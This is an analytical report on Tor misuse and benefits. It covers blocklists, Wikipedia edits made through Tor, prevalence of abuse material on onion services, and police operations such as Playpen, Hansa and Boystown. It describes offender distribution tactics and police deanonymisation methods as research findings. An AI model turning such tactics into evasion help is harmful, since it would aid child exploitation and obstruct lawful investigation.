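A request from Tor was about 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere, so a site owner could reasonably treat it with more suspicion. But only 1.26 percent of all the attacks came through Tor. If every site had blocked it, they would have rejected about 380 legitimate requests for each attack they stopped, and the attackers might have switched to another proxy.

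Akamai also found that visitors from Tor were about as likely to make a purchase as other visitors, which is good evidence that many of them were ordinary customers. It is weaker evidence about anonymous customers, since a shop usually knows who is paying.

Bots can also distort comparisons between Tor and other traffic. Singh and colleagues cite the security company Imperva Incapsula, which recorded attacks for two and a half weeks. About 49 percent of the attacks came from Tor, but the share fell to about 7 percent when the company excluded well-known bots that it could recognize without looking at their addresses.

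### How many sites turn Tor users away

Two groups of researchers measured how these bad reputations affected Tor users. For *Do You See What I See?*, Khattak, Fifield and colleagues tried to contact almost every address on the older, IPv4 part of the internet, both through Tor exits and from ordinary university computers. They repeated the scans and slowed down their software to avoid mistaking lost messages for blocking. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary web connections refused those from Tor.

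Khattak and colleagues also loaded the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every exit, and found that 3.67 percent of the sites blocked Tor users. Some of these sites had decided to block Tor. Others ran automated defenses that responded to abuse from one exit by blocking everyone who used it, a problem the researchers call "fate-sharing". Some blocklists could also shut out people who had never used Tor. One included by default all 256 addresses in the same block as a Tor exit.

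Singh and colleagues found much more discrimination a year later. They visited the 500 most popular sites through 100 randomly chosen exits and ten of their own, and compared screenshots with those from a university computer. They counted a visit as discrimination if the site blocked it or demanded something extra, such as a CAPTCHA. This happened on 20 percent of home-page visits.

Much of the increase came from better methods. The earlier researchers fetched pages with a simple program and looked mainly for error codes, so they missed sites that sent a refusal with a success code. Singh and colleagues ran both methods on the same day, with the same sites and exits, and the older method detected less discrimination.

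A site can load its home page normally for Tor users and still restrict what they do next. Tumblr let Tor users in but gave them a CAPTCHA when they searched, and IMDb blocked them when they tried to log in. On the 62 sites where the researchers could test logging in, the rate of discrimination against Tor users rose from 17 percent on the home page to almost 25 percent after a login attempt. The sites run these accounts themselves, and a login gives them a better way to judge a user than her IP address does.

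About half of the sites discriminated against fewer than 5 percent of the exits, which suggests they were reacting to particular addresses. Another 11 percent discriminated against more than 70 percent. Search engines discriminated least, and shopping sites and social networks discriminated most.

The researchers also had access to 110 collections of suspicious addresses, most of them commercial blocklists. In February 2017, 88 percent of Tor exits were on at least one of the lists that normally add an address only after abuse. The figure was 69 percent for the commercial VPN HideMyAss, about 10 percent for the free VPN service VPN Gate, and 0.3 percent for a large American university.

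Six of the 84 blocklists that included Tor addresses added them as a matter of policy, without waiting for abuse. The researchers launched ten exits at addresses that had never been on a blocklist. Within three hours, all ten were on one of these six lists, before their users had much chance to misbehave. Popular sites discriminated against about 9 percent of visits the day before the launch and about 20 percent on launch day, but the researchers also switched to their better method on launch day, so part of the increase is artificial.

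Exit policy made no visible difference to blocklisting either, so an operator could follow all the usual advice and still give users an address with a bad reputation. Some lists removed addresses after a few hours. Singh and colleagues considered this fairer to everyone, because a site could stop an attack without blocking the people who used the same exit the next day.

### What happened when Tor users could edit Wikipedia

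Most websites that block Tor can't measure what they lose by doing so. Wikipedia is an exception because its block repeatedly let edits through and it stores every edit. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2019) matched the addresses in Wikipedia's records with old lists of Tor exits and found 11,363 edits to the English edition made through Tor between 2007 and March 2018.

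Wikipedia had tried to keep such edits out since at least 2005. Its administrators and bots banned exit addresses 45,130 times during the period. They mentioned vandalism in less than 2 percent of these bans and Tor itself in 77 percent. Edits got through when the blocking software missed a relay that had gone offline and come back, or when a ban expired while the relay was still running. Wikipedia closed most of these gaps by the end of 2013.

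The researchers compared the Tor edits with the same number of edits from each of three other groups, made in the same months. One group edited without an account and without Tor, so that Wikipedia published their internet addresses. Another consisted of people making the first edit from a new account, and the last of people who had used their account before. The researchers measured quality in three main ways:

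| Editors | Edits to articles later undone | Edits that reviewers judged not damaging | Average text that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Tor | 41% | 70% | 547 |
| No account | 30% | 72% | 282 |
| First edit from an account | 35% | 65% | 456 |
| Established accounts | 5.5% | 93% | 836 |

The last column counts words and bits of formatting code that remained after seven further revisions. A few very large contributions raise these averages, and the typical edit in the first three groups added ten words or fewer that lasted. For the middle column, reviewers read samples of edits without knowing who had made them. Their judgments showed no statistically significant difference between Tor users and people without accounts.

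By these two measures, Tor users did about as well as other newcomers, but other editors undid their work more often. Prejudice may explain a little of this difference. About 8 percent of the reasons editors gave for undoing Tor users' work had to do with Tor, bans or hidden identities. Most of the difference arose because some Tor users were undoing other people's edits. They did this far more than other editors without accounts, and the community let only 29 percent of these reversals stand. Among the remaining edits, 64 percent of those from Tor survived, compared with 65 percent of those from new accounts.

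Wikipedia forbids anyone to undo edits on the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Tor makes this rule easy to break, because a user who gets a new exit address looks like a new person. Tran and colleagues found 102 possible violations through Tor and only 13 in the three comparison groups combined, though they had to use a somewhat different method to search those groups. Many of the reversals were on discussion pages, where a Tor user would delete an administrator's warning about vandalism.

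The most distinctive problem with Tor users was therefore that some of them escaped limits meant for individuals, not that their contributions were generally bad. An AI company that offered unlinkable access could expect the same problem with any per-person usage limit.

*A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (Champion, McDonald and colleagues, 2019) examined 500 sessions from the same collection more closely, using the surrounding edits and discussions to work out what each person was trying to do. The most common type was everyday work, such as fixing capital letters or updating bus schedules, which made up 37 percent of sessions. One user corrected the exchange rate of an Asian currency, and the researchers confirmed that the new figure was right to four decimal places.

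About 31 percent of sessions showed bad faith, mainly vandalism and harassment. One user threatened to mutilate an administrator unless Wikipedia unblocked an IP address. The researchers advise caution about these percentages because different people judged different sessions and nobody measured how much they agreed.

Other sessions suggest why someone might want to hide their IP address. A person editing from a home connection accused a mining company of complicity in torture and genocide, then deleted the text. Minutes later, similar accusations appeared through Tor, soon followed by better-sourced material. Champion and colleagues think the same person probably switched to Tor after realizing that their home IP address was visible to anyone. An editor using an IP address registered to the company later removed the section. Tor users in general edited more articles on politics, religion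 and technology than others did, and fewer on sports.

The main weakness of both studies is that nobody knows how the people who got past the block differ from those who would edit without it. Many Tor users surely gave up when they saw that Wikipedia had blocked them. Those who succeeded may have been lucky, or they may have kept trying new exits because they had a grudge or a cause. The researchers also couldn't identify people who used Tor while logged in, since Wikipedia doesn't publish their IP addresses.

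Announcing an end to the block could change the mix again by attracting people Wikipedia had banned. For the same reason, a company that quietly tested anonymous access to an AI model might see less abuse than it would after announcing it. Wikipedia's experience does show that anonymous visitors have more than a little to offer. Tran and colleagues believe the potential benefits of finding a way to let them edit may outweigh the harm.

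### Harm that nobody reports

Few researchers have measured ordinary use directly. Tran and colleagues cite a finding by Mani and colleagues that 80 percent of the websites Tor users visited were among the million most popular. This is consistent with most users being ordinary people, although spammers and thieves with stolen passwords would also go to popular sites.

More recent studies have looked at Tor traffic for other purposes. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024) recorded traffic patterns at exit relays to learn how well an observer could guess which sites people visit. To protect users, the researchers had their relays ignore 80 to 98 percent of circuits at random and scrambled data with a secret value that they later destroyed. Such precautions are necessary, but they make it hard to learn which users did any harm.

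*TORCHLIGHT* (2025) comes closer to measuring abuse. It monitored traffic at exits for attacks on internet-connected devices, including attacks that used previously unknown flaws. Researchers usually study such attacks with decoy devices, which imitate only certain products and miss attacks on others. Neither study gives a new estimate of the share of Tor users who cause harm, so the figures from 2015 to 2017 remain the main evidence, even though the web and Tor have changed a lot since then.

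Complaints leave out some kinds of abuse, such as attacks on household devices. A shop's administrator reads the server's logs and can look up who owns an address, but the owner of a hacked camera probably doesn't know it was attacked. Someone who receives threats on social media may be terrified, but she never sees the sender's internet address, so she complains to the platform or the police. This may partly explain why only about 90 of the 8,370 emails were about harassment.

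Complaint counts also reflect how often abuse happens more than how serious it is. A password-guessing program can trigger automatic emails from hundreds of servers, while a person who spends an evening on Tor planning a murder may trigger none, because reading websites doesn't disrupt them. Two of the messages that the University of Hamburg received about its exit were requests from law enforcement, and a count of complaints would give each the same weight as a notice about a port scan.

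A study of this size could hardly detect very rare crimes. Suppose one in every 100,000 Tor users committed a grave crime through the network each year. With two million users, that would be about 20 crimes a year. Singh and colleagues' ten exits carried about 3 percent of the traffic for less than half a year, so they probably would not have carried any of them. Even if they had, a victim would have had to trace the address and write to the operator for the crime to appear in the study.

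## Surveys of what onion services host and who visits them

Complaints about exit relays provide little information about onion services, because visits to these services never pass through an exit relay. Researchers have to find the services' addresses and examine the sites to learn what they host. In the most detailed recent survey, about a fifth of the sites shared child sexual abuse material. People arguing about Tor often confuse this share of sites with the share of visitors who go to such sites.

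### How researchers find the sites

Nobody has a complete list of onion services. Early researchers collected addresses from Tor's directory relays, which stored each service's list of introduction points and, under Tor's old address format, could also read its address. For *The Tor Dark Net* (2015), Owen and Savage ran 40 of these relays for six months. Each service used six of about 3,000 directory relays at a time and switched to others every day, so any service that stayed online long enough eventually used one of the 40. They estimated that about 45,000 services were online on an average day. Only 15 percent were long-lived.

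Many onion services aren't websites. In *Content and popularity analysis of Tor hidden services* (2013), Biryukov, Pustogarov and colleagues collected records of 39,824 services in February 2013 but classified the content of only 3,050 websites.

Tor's current onion service format hides addresses from the directory relays, so researchers now rely on crawlers, programs that start from known sites and follow links. A crawler misses any service that nobody links to, such as a private chat between two friends.

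### What the sites host

*Structure and Content of the Visible Darknet* (Avarikioti, Brunner and colleagues, 2018) followed links to more than 34,000 onion services, 10,000 of which were online. It used trained software to sort their content and found that about half appeared to be legal, including blogs, activism and software repositories. *A Broad Evaluation of the Tor English Content Ecosystem* (Zabihimayvan and Doran, 2019) collected more than 150,000 pages and found that markets for illegal drugs and services were the most common type of site.

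In *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024) criticize the 2019 survey for not mentioning abuse material. They suspect that some researchers have left such findings out of their papers without explanation.

Their own crawlers collected content from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For legal and ethical reasons they never opened an image or video, and judged each site by its text, including file names and captions. They also read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen sites for each year and recorded how many shared abuse material:

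| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 27.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

"About a fifth" is therefore a fair summary of the years since 2020 but not of the two years before. The share may have jumped because abuse material became more common or because the crawlers reached different sites. Nurmi and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Guitton that found abuse material on 206 of 1,171 services, or 17.6 percent, and a 2014 estimate that works out to roughly half that percentage.

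Duplicates make all these percentages uncertain, because one site can have many addresses. *Snorkeling in dark waters* (2025) reports that about 82 percent of the onion content it analyzed was a copy of other content, and it criticizes earlier large surveys for ignoring duplication.

Nurmi and colleagues did remove copies, which substantially lowered the share of matches in one of their tests. A keyword search matched 2,642 of 10,000 addresses, or 26 percent, but only 306 of the 2,142 distinct sites, or 14 percent. The researchers read sites themselves and found that 20 of these matches were wrong and that about 6 percent of the unmatched sites, or 110, should have matched. The corrected total is 396 sites, or 18.5 percent.

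This is still a share of only the websites that a crawler can reach. Tor Project statistics showed 693,683 onion addresses on one day in January 2023, about four times as many as the crawlers had collected in five years. Nobody has examined the rest, so most of them could be harmless or most could be harmful.

Absolute counts vary even more. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, identified 705 dark web addresses distributing abuse imagery in 2025, according to its *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis*. A research project described in Tampere University's *Tor network research raised an early alarm* (2025) detected 50,000 onion domains that year. This gap must come mostly from how the two groups search and count.

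The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* gives a total of 44,336 onion services since 2017. The Centre's crawler looks for known images, so its count doesn't depend on what sites claim to offer.

### Where the files are

Much of the child sexual abuse material that people find through onion services is stored on the ordinary web. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection has found about 2.9 million images and videos on onion services, and 29.9 million confirmed or suspected ones on ordinary websites that onion services helped people reach. Typically, members of a Tor forum upload files to a commercial file host and share the links on the forum.

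A company that hosts files can act against abuse material even when the Tor Project can't. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by the French telecom company Free that let anyone upload large files through Tor without an account. The service held nearly half of the material that the Centre's crawler detected between 2018 and 2020. After press coverage in 2021, Free deleted the files the Centre had reported and began accepting uploads only from its own internet customers. A Forbes reporter judged the service useless to pedophiles after these changes.

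Barker and colleagues also found that offenders were willing to use file hosts that required an account, as long as they could open one without identifying themselves. This is evidence for identity checks, at least on services that store files for strangers. Requiring only a pseudonymous account would not have had the same effect as identity checks, although offenders could still avoid the checks by moving to a host that doesn't require them.

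### Sites, requests and people

Owen and Savage counted how often Tor users' software requested each onion service's introduction points from relays they ran, and found that child abuse sites drew the most requests. Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedophiles Seem to Make Up a Huge Chunk of Anonymized Web Traffic* reported the result as more than four in five visits. In an essay for Lawfare, Levine and Lynn write that 83 percent of onion service "traffic" involves such sites.

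The relays counted directory requests, not visits or traffic. Nick Mathewson explains in *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that a person who spends hours on one onion service makes about one directory request, while a person who spends a second on each of 100 services makes about 100. Bugs in older versions of Tor also caused many extra requests for services that were often offline. Some requests probably came from programs, perhaps including those run by groups that monitor abuse sites. Owen told IT Pro, in *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*, that nobody knew what proportion of the requests came from people. In the 2013 data that Biryukov and colleagues studied, the most requested services were related to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that contact a server automatically.

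In a hypothetical network with 1,000 Tor users and 100 onion sites, 20 of the sites share abuse material. On a given day, 930 users visit only ordinary websites. Another 60 each visit one lawful onion service, such as a newspaper's tip line, and make one directory request. The remaining ten each try 12 abuse sites. Because these sites are unreliable, each user's software makes two directory requests per site, for a total of 240 across the ten users.

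| What a researcher counts | Related to abuse | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion sites | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Directory requests | 240 | 300 | 80% |
| People who use onion services | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| All Tor users | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

These numbers are invented, and the true share of users could be higher or lower than 1 percent. The example shows that a fifth of sites and four-fifths of requests are consistent with a small minority of users.

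Even a small minority of Tor's millions of users can be many people. Kidflix, a child sexual abuse site that police shut down in 2025, had 1.8 million user accounts, according to Tampere University. One person can open several accounts, but the site's own records are better evidence of its popularity than directory requests are.

Searches are another clue to demand. Nurmi and colleagues analyzed five years of queries to Ahmia, Nurmi's search engine for onion sites. They grouped a user's searches into one session when each came within five minutes of the last. Of 110,133,715 sessions, 11.1 percent included an explicit search for abuse material. The share of individual queries was lower, about one in 15.

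Neither figure is a share of Tor users. Someone who searches every night adds hundreds of sessions, and someone who already knows a site's address adds none. Ahmia also removed abuse sites from its results throughout the period, so people determined to find them had reason to look elsewhere.

### Does visiting an onion service suggest a crime?

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson tried to estimate how many Tor users visit onion services. They monitored about 1 percent of Tor's entry relays from December 31, 2018, to August 18, 2019, with a short break in May. Monitoring an entry relay doesn't reveal which site a user visits. But connecting to an onion service involves directory lookups and other patterns that the researchers used to distinguish it from ordinary browsing, according to Creative Collaboration's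 *Does Tor provide more benefit or harm?* (2020).

On an average day in an average country, 6.7 percent of Tor users connected to onion services. Grouped by Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, the share was 7.8 percent in "free" countries, 6.7 percent in "partially free" ones and 4.8 percent in "not free" ones. The researchers concluded that Tor's potential harms cluster in free countries and its benefits in repressive ones.

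This conclusion depends on the assumption that a visit to an onion service probably indicates illicit use, which the researchers acknowledged they couldn't prove. Isabela Bagueros, then the Tor Project's executive director, called the assumption flawed because Facebook, the BBC, The New York Times, ProtonMail and SecureDrop all use onion services. She also said the copy of the paper the Tor Project received didn't explain the method well enough for anyone to check it. Lindner, in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, replied that some onion services are obviously harmless but most of the traffic goes to socially harmful content.

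Lindner's reply relies on the earlier studies of popularity, which counted requests rather than people. The existence of a BBC onion service doesn't settle the matter either, since it doesn't show how many people use the service. The researchers measured the use of a technology, and inferring harm from that use remains a guess. It is also doubtful that visits to ordinary websites are benign. The password guessing and vandalism in the exit data were aimed at ordinary websites, and downloads from file hosts that abuse forums link to also count as visits to ordinary websites.

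The gap between countries might arise because censorship leads more people to use Tor for ordinary browsing. For example, 78 of 1,000 Tor users in a free country might visit onion services, or 7.8 percent. If the government then began blocking foreign news sites, another 625 people might install Tor to read them. The same 78 people would then make up 4.8 percent of 1,625 users, and the harm would be unchanged. A gap produced this way would support the claim that people in repressive countries get more ordinary benefit from Tor, but not that they do less harm with it.

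Even if every visit to an onion service were criminal, the study would suggest that more than nine in ten Tor users in free countries used the network for something else on a typical day.

### Could Tor block the worst sites?

The Tor Project can't take down an onion site because it doesn't host the site or know where the server is. The Tor Project tells people who find abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, and adds that its staff don't view reported links. Blocking the site's address inside Tor is another matter, and here the design gets in the way:

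1. The service derives a temporary "blinded" key from the permanent public key in its address, and regularly replaces it.
2. It uploads its introduction points to several directory relays under the blinded key. The choice of relays changes daily.
3. The relays can't work backward from the blinded key to the address, so they don't know whose information they hold.
4. A visitor who knows the address can calculate the same blinded key and ask for the information.

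Because of step 4, relay operators with a list of abuse sites could make the same calculation and refuse to serve those keys. A contributor to the Tor forum thread *Are Onion Addresses Visible to Tor's Directory Services?* counted 4,776 directory relays and argued that blocking a site would require most of their operators, in many countries, to cooperate and run modified software. If only a few relays refused to serve a site's key, visitors could get the information from others. The contributor concluded that the Tor Project itself could not block a site.

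This understates the Tor Project's influence. The Tor Project writes the software that relays run, and the directory authorities already remove relays running outdated versions. In principle, the Tor Project could add a blocklist to a new version, and the authorities could require relays to run it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection similarly argues that Tor's history of defending its network shows it could act against abuse too. The Centre told The Guardian's *Privacy at a cost* (2025) that it had sent the Tor Project more than 19,000 notifications and that the Tor Project had taken no action in response.

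Installing a blocklist would be easier than making it effective, because a site's operator can create a new address for free and announce it on a forum. The large number of copies suggests that many sites already have spare addresses. Still, blocking would make sites less reliable and harder for newcomers to find.

Critics have proposed ways to block abuse sites while guarding against overreach. Owenson told HSToday, a security news site, that Tor could publish a blocklist of the worst sites so that anyone could check it. But a readable list would also help people find those sites, and a list of blinded keys would be safer but much harder for the public to check. Nurmi suggested to The Guardian that several parties in different countries should have to approve each block with their own cryptographic keys, so that no single authority could censor a site.

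Barker and colleagues want the Tor Project to stop developing onion services, or at least add safeguards, and argue that people could still use Tor to browse the ordinary web anonymously. Levine adds in The Guardian that volunteers cannot donate a relay without also supporting the abuse sites. But ending onion services would deprive newspapers and their sources of a tool that hides both ends of a conversation, and offenders could keep using existing software or move to another network.

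The Tor Project refuses to build any form of censorship into Tor. In *Why don't you prevent bad people from doing bad things*, it says the system is meant to stop anyone from censoring, "even us". It rejects both blocking and tracing certain people because either would create a backdoor that repressive governments could exploit. It also argues that without Tor, criminals would turn to botnets, stolen phones and the mail, while abuse survivors would lose a private place to seek support.

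The backdoor argument is stronger against blocking users than against blocking sites, because a relay can refuse to serve a known address without learning who asked for it. But once a blocklist existed, a government could demand that Tor add a dissident's site to it. The Tor Project can currently answer that it has no such list. It could no longer say that if it created one, even if the first sites listed were all indefensible.

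### Filtering searches and offering help

Search engines can filter onion sites without any change to Tor. In March 2023, Nurmi and colleagues tested the 26 most visited Tor search engines and found that 21 returned abuse material, including four that promoted it. The remaining five tried to block it.

The researchers built a filter from 404 explicit phrases that search engines could share. It flagged 85.4 percent of abuse sites and passed 98.6 percent of others. Among 1,000 sites, 200 of them abuse sites, it would catch about 171, miss 29 and wrongly remove 11 lawful ones. They left out ambiguous phrases to avoid censoring legal material. In November 2023, though, Nurmi decided that Ahmia would filter all sexual searches and accepted that this would affect lawful users.

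Like an AI company, a search engine can refuse a request without knowing who made it, but the person can then try one of the 21 engines that don't refuse. People also find onion sites in other ways. In a 2018 survey of Tor users that Nurmi and colleagues cite, 46 percent had found sites through search engines and 48 percent through social networks.

When someone searches for abuse material, three popular Tor search engines show only links to self-help programs. They also invited these searchers to take an anonymous survey, which received 11,470 responses between May 2021 and February 2023. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 48.1 percent wanted to stop viewing the material and 61.6 percent had tried. Only 14 percent had sought help, and nearly three-quarters of them hadn't been able to get it. Another 21.4 percent said they were afraid to seek it.

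People who volunteer for such a survey are probably more troubled by their behavior than those who close the page, and one person could answer more than once. But the fear of seeking help is a good reason not to ask for names, since an identity check would drive away the people who might accept treatment.

It is less clear whether the help works. Nurmi and colleagues report that people who started one self-help program were very likely to continue it, and they cite a clinical trial in which anonymous online therapy reduced the use of abuse material. The Canadian Centre told The Guardian that treatment programs do little to curb offending on onion services, partly because the users there aren't the ones looking for help. The forums it monitors have continued to grow.

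## Police cases: finding offenders who gave no name

Neither the Tor Project nor a relay operator can give the police a user's name, yet police have arrested well over a thousand people who relied on Tor to hide their identity. In most of the well-documented cases, police used evidence from outside the network, such as a site operator's careless mistake, a seized server, a delivery address or a payment. In at least one investigation, German police traced people through the network itself.

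### Silk Road

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first large drug market to run as an onion service. It looked much like eBay. Vendors listed drugs, and buyers paid in bitcoin and left reviews. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) cites an FBI estimate of about $200 million in sales before US authorities closed the site in October 2013.

Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, went by the name Dread Pirate Roberts. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) reports that investigators joined the site under new accounts, took over the accounts of users who had agreed to cooperate, and bought drugs. They arrested Ulbricht while he was logged in as Roberts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we still trust Tor* blames his downfall on "shockingly dumb missteps" and reports that Dingledine, writing for the Tor Project that day, saw no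 evidence that anyone had broken Tor.

The police may need only one mistake to find an anonymous offender. A person who runs a busy site for more than two years has far more chances to make one than someone who wants a few answers from an AI model.

### Playpen

Steven Chase of Florida started Playpen, a site for sharing child sexual abuse material, in August 2014. That December he accidentally revealed the server's internet address. A foreign police agency noticed and told the FBI. The FBI then copied the site, searched email accounts and traced payments to Chase. An agent quoted by Law & Crime called these "normal investigative steps."

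This exposed the man who ran Playpen, but Tor still hid its visitors' internet addresses. So after arresting Chase in February 2015, the FBI kept the site running on a government server in Virginia. With a judge's permission, it used software that made visitors' computers report their real addresses. Agents then asked internet providers which customers had those addresses, and got separate warrants to search their homes.

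The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise* reports at least 350 arrests in the United States and 520 abroad by the time Chase was sentenced. By then, US prosecutors had charged 51 people with personally abusing children, and investigators had identified or rescued 55 American children and at least 186 in other countries.

The searches led to years of litigation. The judge who signed the warrant sat in Virginia and could generally authorize searches only in her own district, but the software searched computers all over the country. James Taylor and Steven Smith, two defendants from Alabama, argued that the courts should throw out the evidence.

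In *United States v. Taylor* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the warrant had been void from the start but still let prosecutors use the evidence. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and these officers had told the judge what they planned and reasonably relied on her approval. Ten other appeals courts had already refused to suppress evidence from the same warrant. Tjoflat (2019), dissenting on this point in *United States v. Steven Vincent Smith*, would have excluded the evidence. A change to the federal rules after the warrant was issued allows judges to approve remote searches of this kind.

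### Hansa

Dutch police planned their takeover of the drug market Hansa to catch people fleeing another market. After a tip about the server's location, a yearlong investigation led to the arrest of Hansa's administrators in Germany. In June 2017 the police moved a copy of the site to their own servers and began running it in secret.

In early July the FBI took down AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it. Team leader Petra Haandrikman told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the FBI wanted users to think the owners had run off with their money. Many users moved to Hansa, whose user count rose eightfold. The police had to stop new registrations for a few days to keep up with the orders.

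The police also turned off the encryption that protected private messages on Hansa, so they could read the street addresses that buyers sent to vendors. DutchNews.nl (2017) reports that the police passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol, the European Union's police agency, and more than 500 Dutch buyers' addresses to delivery companies. Tor had hidden where these buyers connected from, but they still had to give vendors a delivery address.

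Getting this information involved a moral compromise, because for 27 days the police ran a market that took about 1,000 orders a day, most of them for drugs. Hansa banned the opioid fentanyl only in the last days. Haandrikman said the police had supported the ban, but that one of the site's own staff had started the discussion.

An AI company already has the position that the Dutch police worked hard to gain, but most of its customers have no reason to give it a delivery address.

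### Boystown

Boystown, another site for child sexual abuse material, operated from 2019 to April 2021 and had more than 400,000 accounts. German federal police investigated for over a year without success. Then, according to heise online's *"Boystown" forum*, a foreign agency told them that an administrator used a mobile connection from Telefónica, which had almost 43 million mobile customers in Germany.

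Police used the timing of traffic inside Tor to identify the suspect's entry relay. In December 2020 a Frankfurt court ordered Telefónica to record which customers connected to that relay for up to three months. The company stopped after a few days, once police had identified the suspect. heise online's *Boystown investigations* says the method could only produce a short list of suspects, and that convicting one of them still took traditional police work. In 2022 a court sentenced the administrator to more than ten years in prison.

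The order was controversial because it could affect millions of innocent people. Dominik Brodowski, a law professor at Saarland University, told reporters that it at least pushed the limits of German law and may have exceeded them. The court had considered the effect on other customers unavoidable and proportionate to the seriousness of the crimes. Telefónica says it had to comply and that it deleted the other customers' data immediately.

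After German journalists reported the timing method in September 2024, the Tor Project replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believed that the police had identified one user of Ricochet, a chat program that ran over Tor. He had used an old version without protections that Tor had since introduced. The project added that people who use Tor Browser for short periods are less exposed than those who stay connected for a long time.

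The journalists had not shown the Tor Project their documents. Someone who reviewed some of the documents writes on marx.wtf that they show four successful identifications, only two of which involved Ricochet users. The Tor Project later acknowledged the claim that ordinary onion services were also affected, but couldn't confirm what protections those services had. Its reassurance is therefore weakest for people who run onion services and stronger for people who briefly visit websites. Nobody involved claims that the police can unmask Tor users at will.

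### Arrests after a market has closed

Police now often close a market first and look for its customers later. On November 12, 2026, the FBI and Europol announced 354 arrests in Operation TorNado, which had run since May 2025. *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026) reports that 132 of the arrests were in the United States and 59 in Britain. Police also seized 5.7 metric tons of drugs and more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency. In one case, investigators traced two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a vendor in North Carolina.

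The operation looked for people who had traded on five markets that had gone offline, according to *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026). Four of these markets had already provided leads for Operation RapTor, which produced 270 arrests in 2025, according to *270 arrested in a global operation against the dark web* (Notes de Seguretat). A buyer who stopped using a market years ago can still be at risk of arrest, because the market's records may survive on a seized server.

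Payments also leave records. In March 2026 police in 23 countries completed Operation Alice, a five-year investigation of one man suspected of running more than 373,000 onion sites. eucrim's *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* reports that over 90,000 of them advertised child sexual abuse material. Customers registered with an email address and paid in bitcoin, but the seller never sent them anything. Many of the sites looked insignificant on their own. Analysts connected them by comparing cryptocurrency transactions, according to ITPro's *Dark web platforms taken down in international operation*.

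About 10,000 people had paid, and the police identified 440 of them, as TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline* reports. (The case is also a warning about surveys that classify onion sites by their text, since one swindler's empty sites could pass for tens of thousands of sources of abuse material.)

### What closing a market achieves

Police hope these operations will reduce the trade as well as find offenders. Researchers have been able to measure whether the trade shrinks because markets show their listings and reviews to anyone who logs in.

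After Silk Road closed, many of its vendors moved to rival markets. Within six weeks, one rival had twice as many dealers and another had more than four times as many. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries tried again with Operation Onymous. They arrested 17 people and closed three large markets: Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. Two others, Agora and Evolution, survived.

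Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied all five using copies of their pages that an independent researcher had saved. The copies covered 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it, and included 7,280 dealers. Buyers usually review what they buy, so the study used the number of reviews as a measure of sales.

Sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets that the police hadn't touched. They then recovered, and soon appeared to be about twice as high as before the operation. Prices didn't rise, as they might have if dealers had wanted more money for a greater risk. The number of active dealers also recovered almost completely, but most dealers from the closed markets did not reappear under names that the researchers could recognize:

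| Where dealers sold before the operation | Selling on Agora or Evolution 4 weeks later | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The first row could mean that the police scared more than 90 percent of these dealers out of business. But the dealers may have returned under new names, moved to smaller markets or sold drugs in person, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these explanations was right. The saved copies were also incomplete, by an unknown amount that varied from week to week, so the researchers relied on broad trends instead of statistical tests. The doubling of sales is therefore a rough figure. Sales had also been growing before the operation, and nobody knows how high they would have gone without it.

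*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covered 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015 and used statistical tests. The number of vendor names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police campaign across 17 countries. It fell by 910 after Evolution, by then the largest market, closed without a police operation. Evolution's closure therefore had a larger immediate effect on vendors than the police campaign.

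The Hansa operation was meant to do more lasting damage by making people afraid that the police might also be running the next market. Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for this effect on Dream Market, which became the leading market afterwards. They looked up the names and encryption keys of all 220 vendors who registered on its forum in July and August 2017, using a search engine covering many markets. Vendors keep the same key for a long time so that customers can recognize them.

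About half of the 220 vendors had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no traceable past. After the Dutch police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of vendors arriving from there stopped growing, while the number without a past kept rising. The researchers suspect that many of these apparent newcomers were old vendors who had abandoned their names. A vendor who does this out of fear loses every good review and has to win customers from scratch, even if the police never catch them.

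This is plausible but not proven. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have moved to Dream Market in any case. Some of the newcomers may really have been new. The study doesn't give the usual share of newcomers for comparison, and it ended about six weeks after Hansa closed. In November 2017, the University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* reported that demand seemed unchanged, although further closures, attacks and extortion had made the markets' future less certain.

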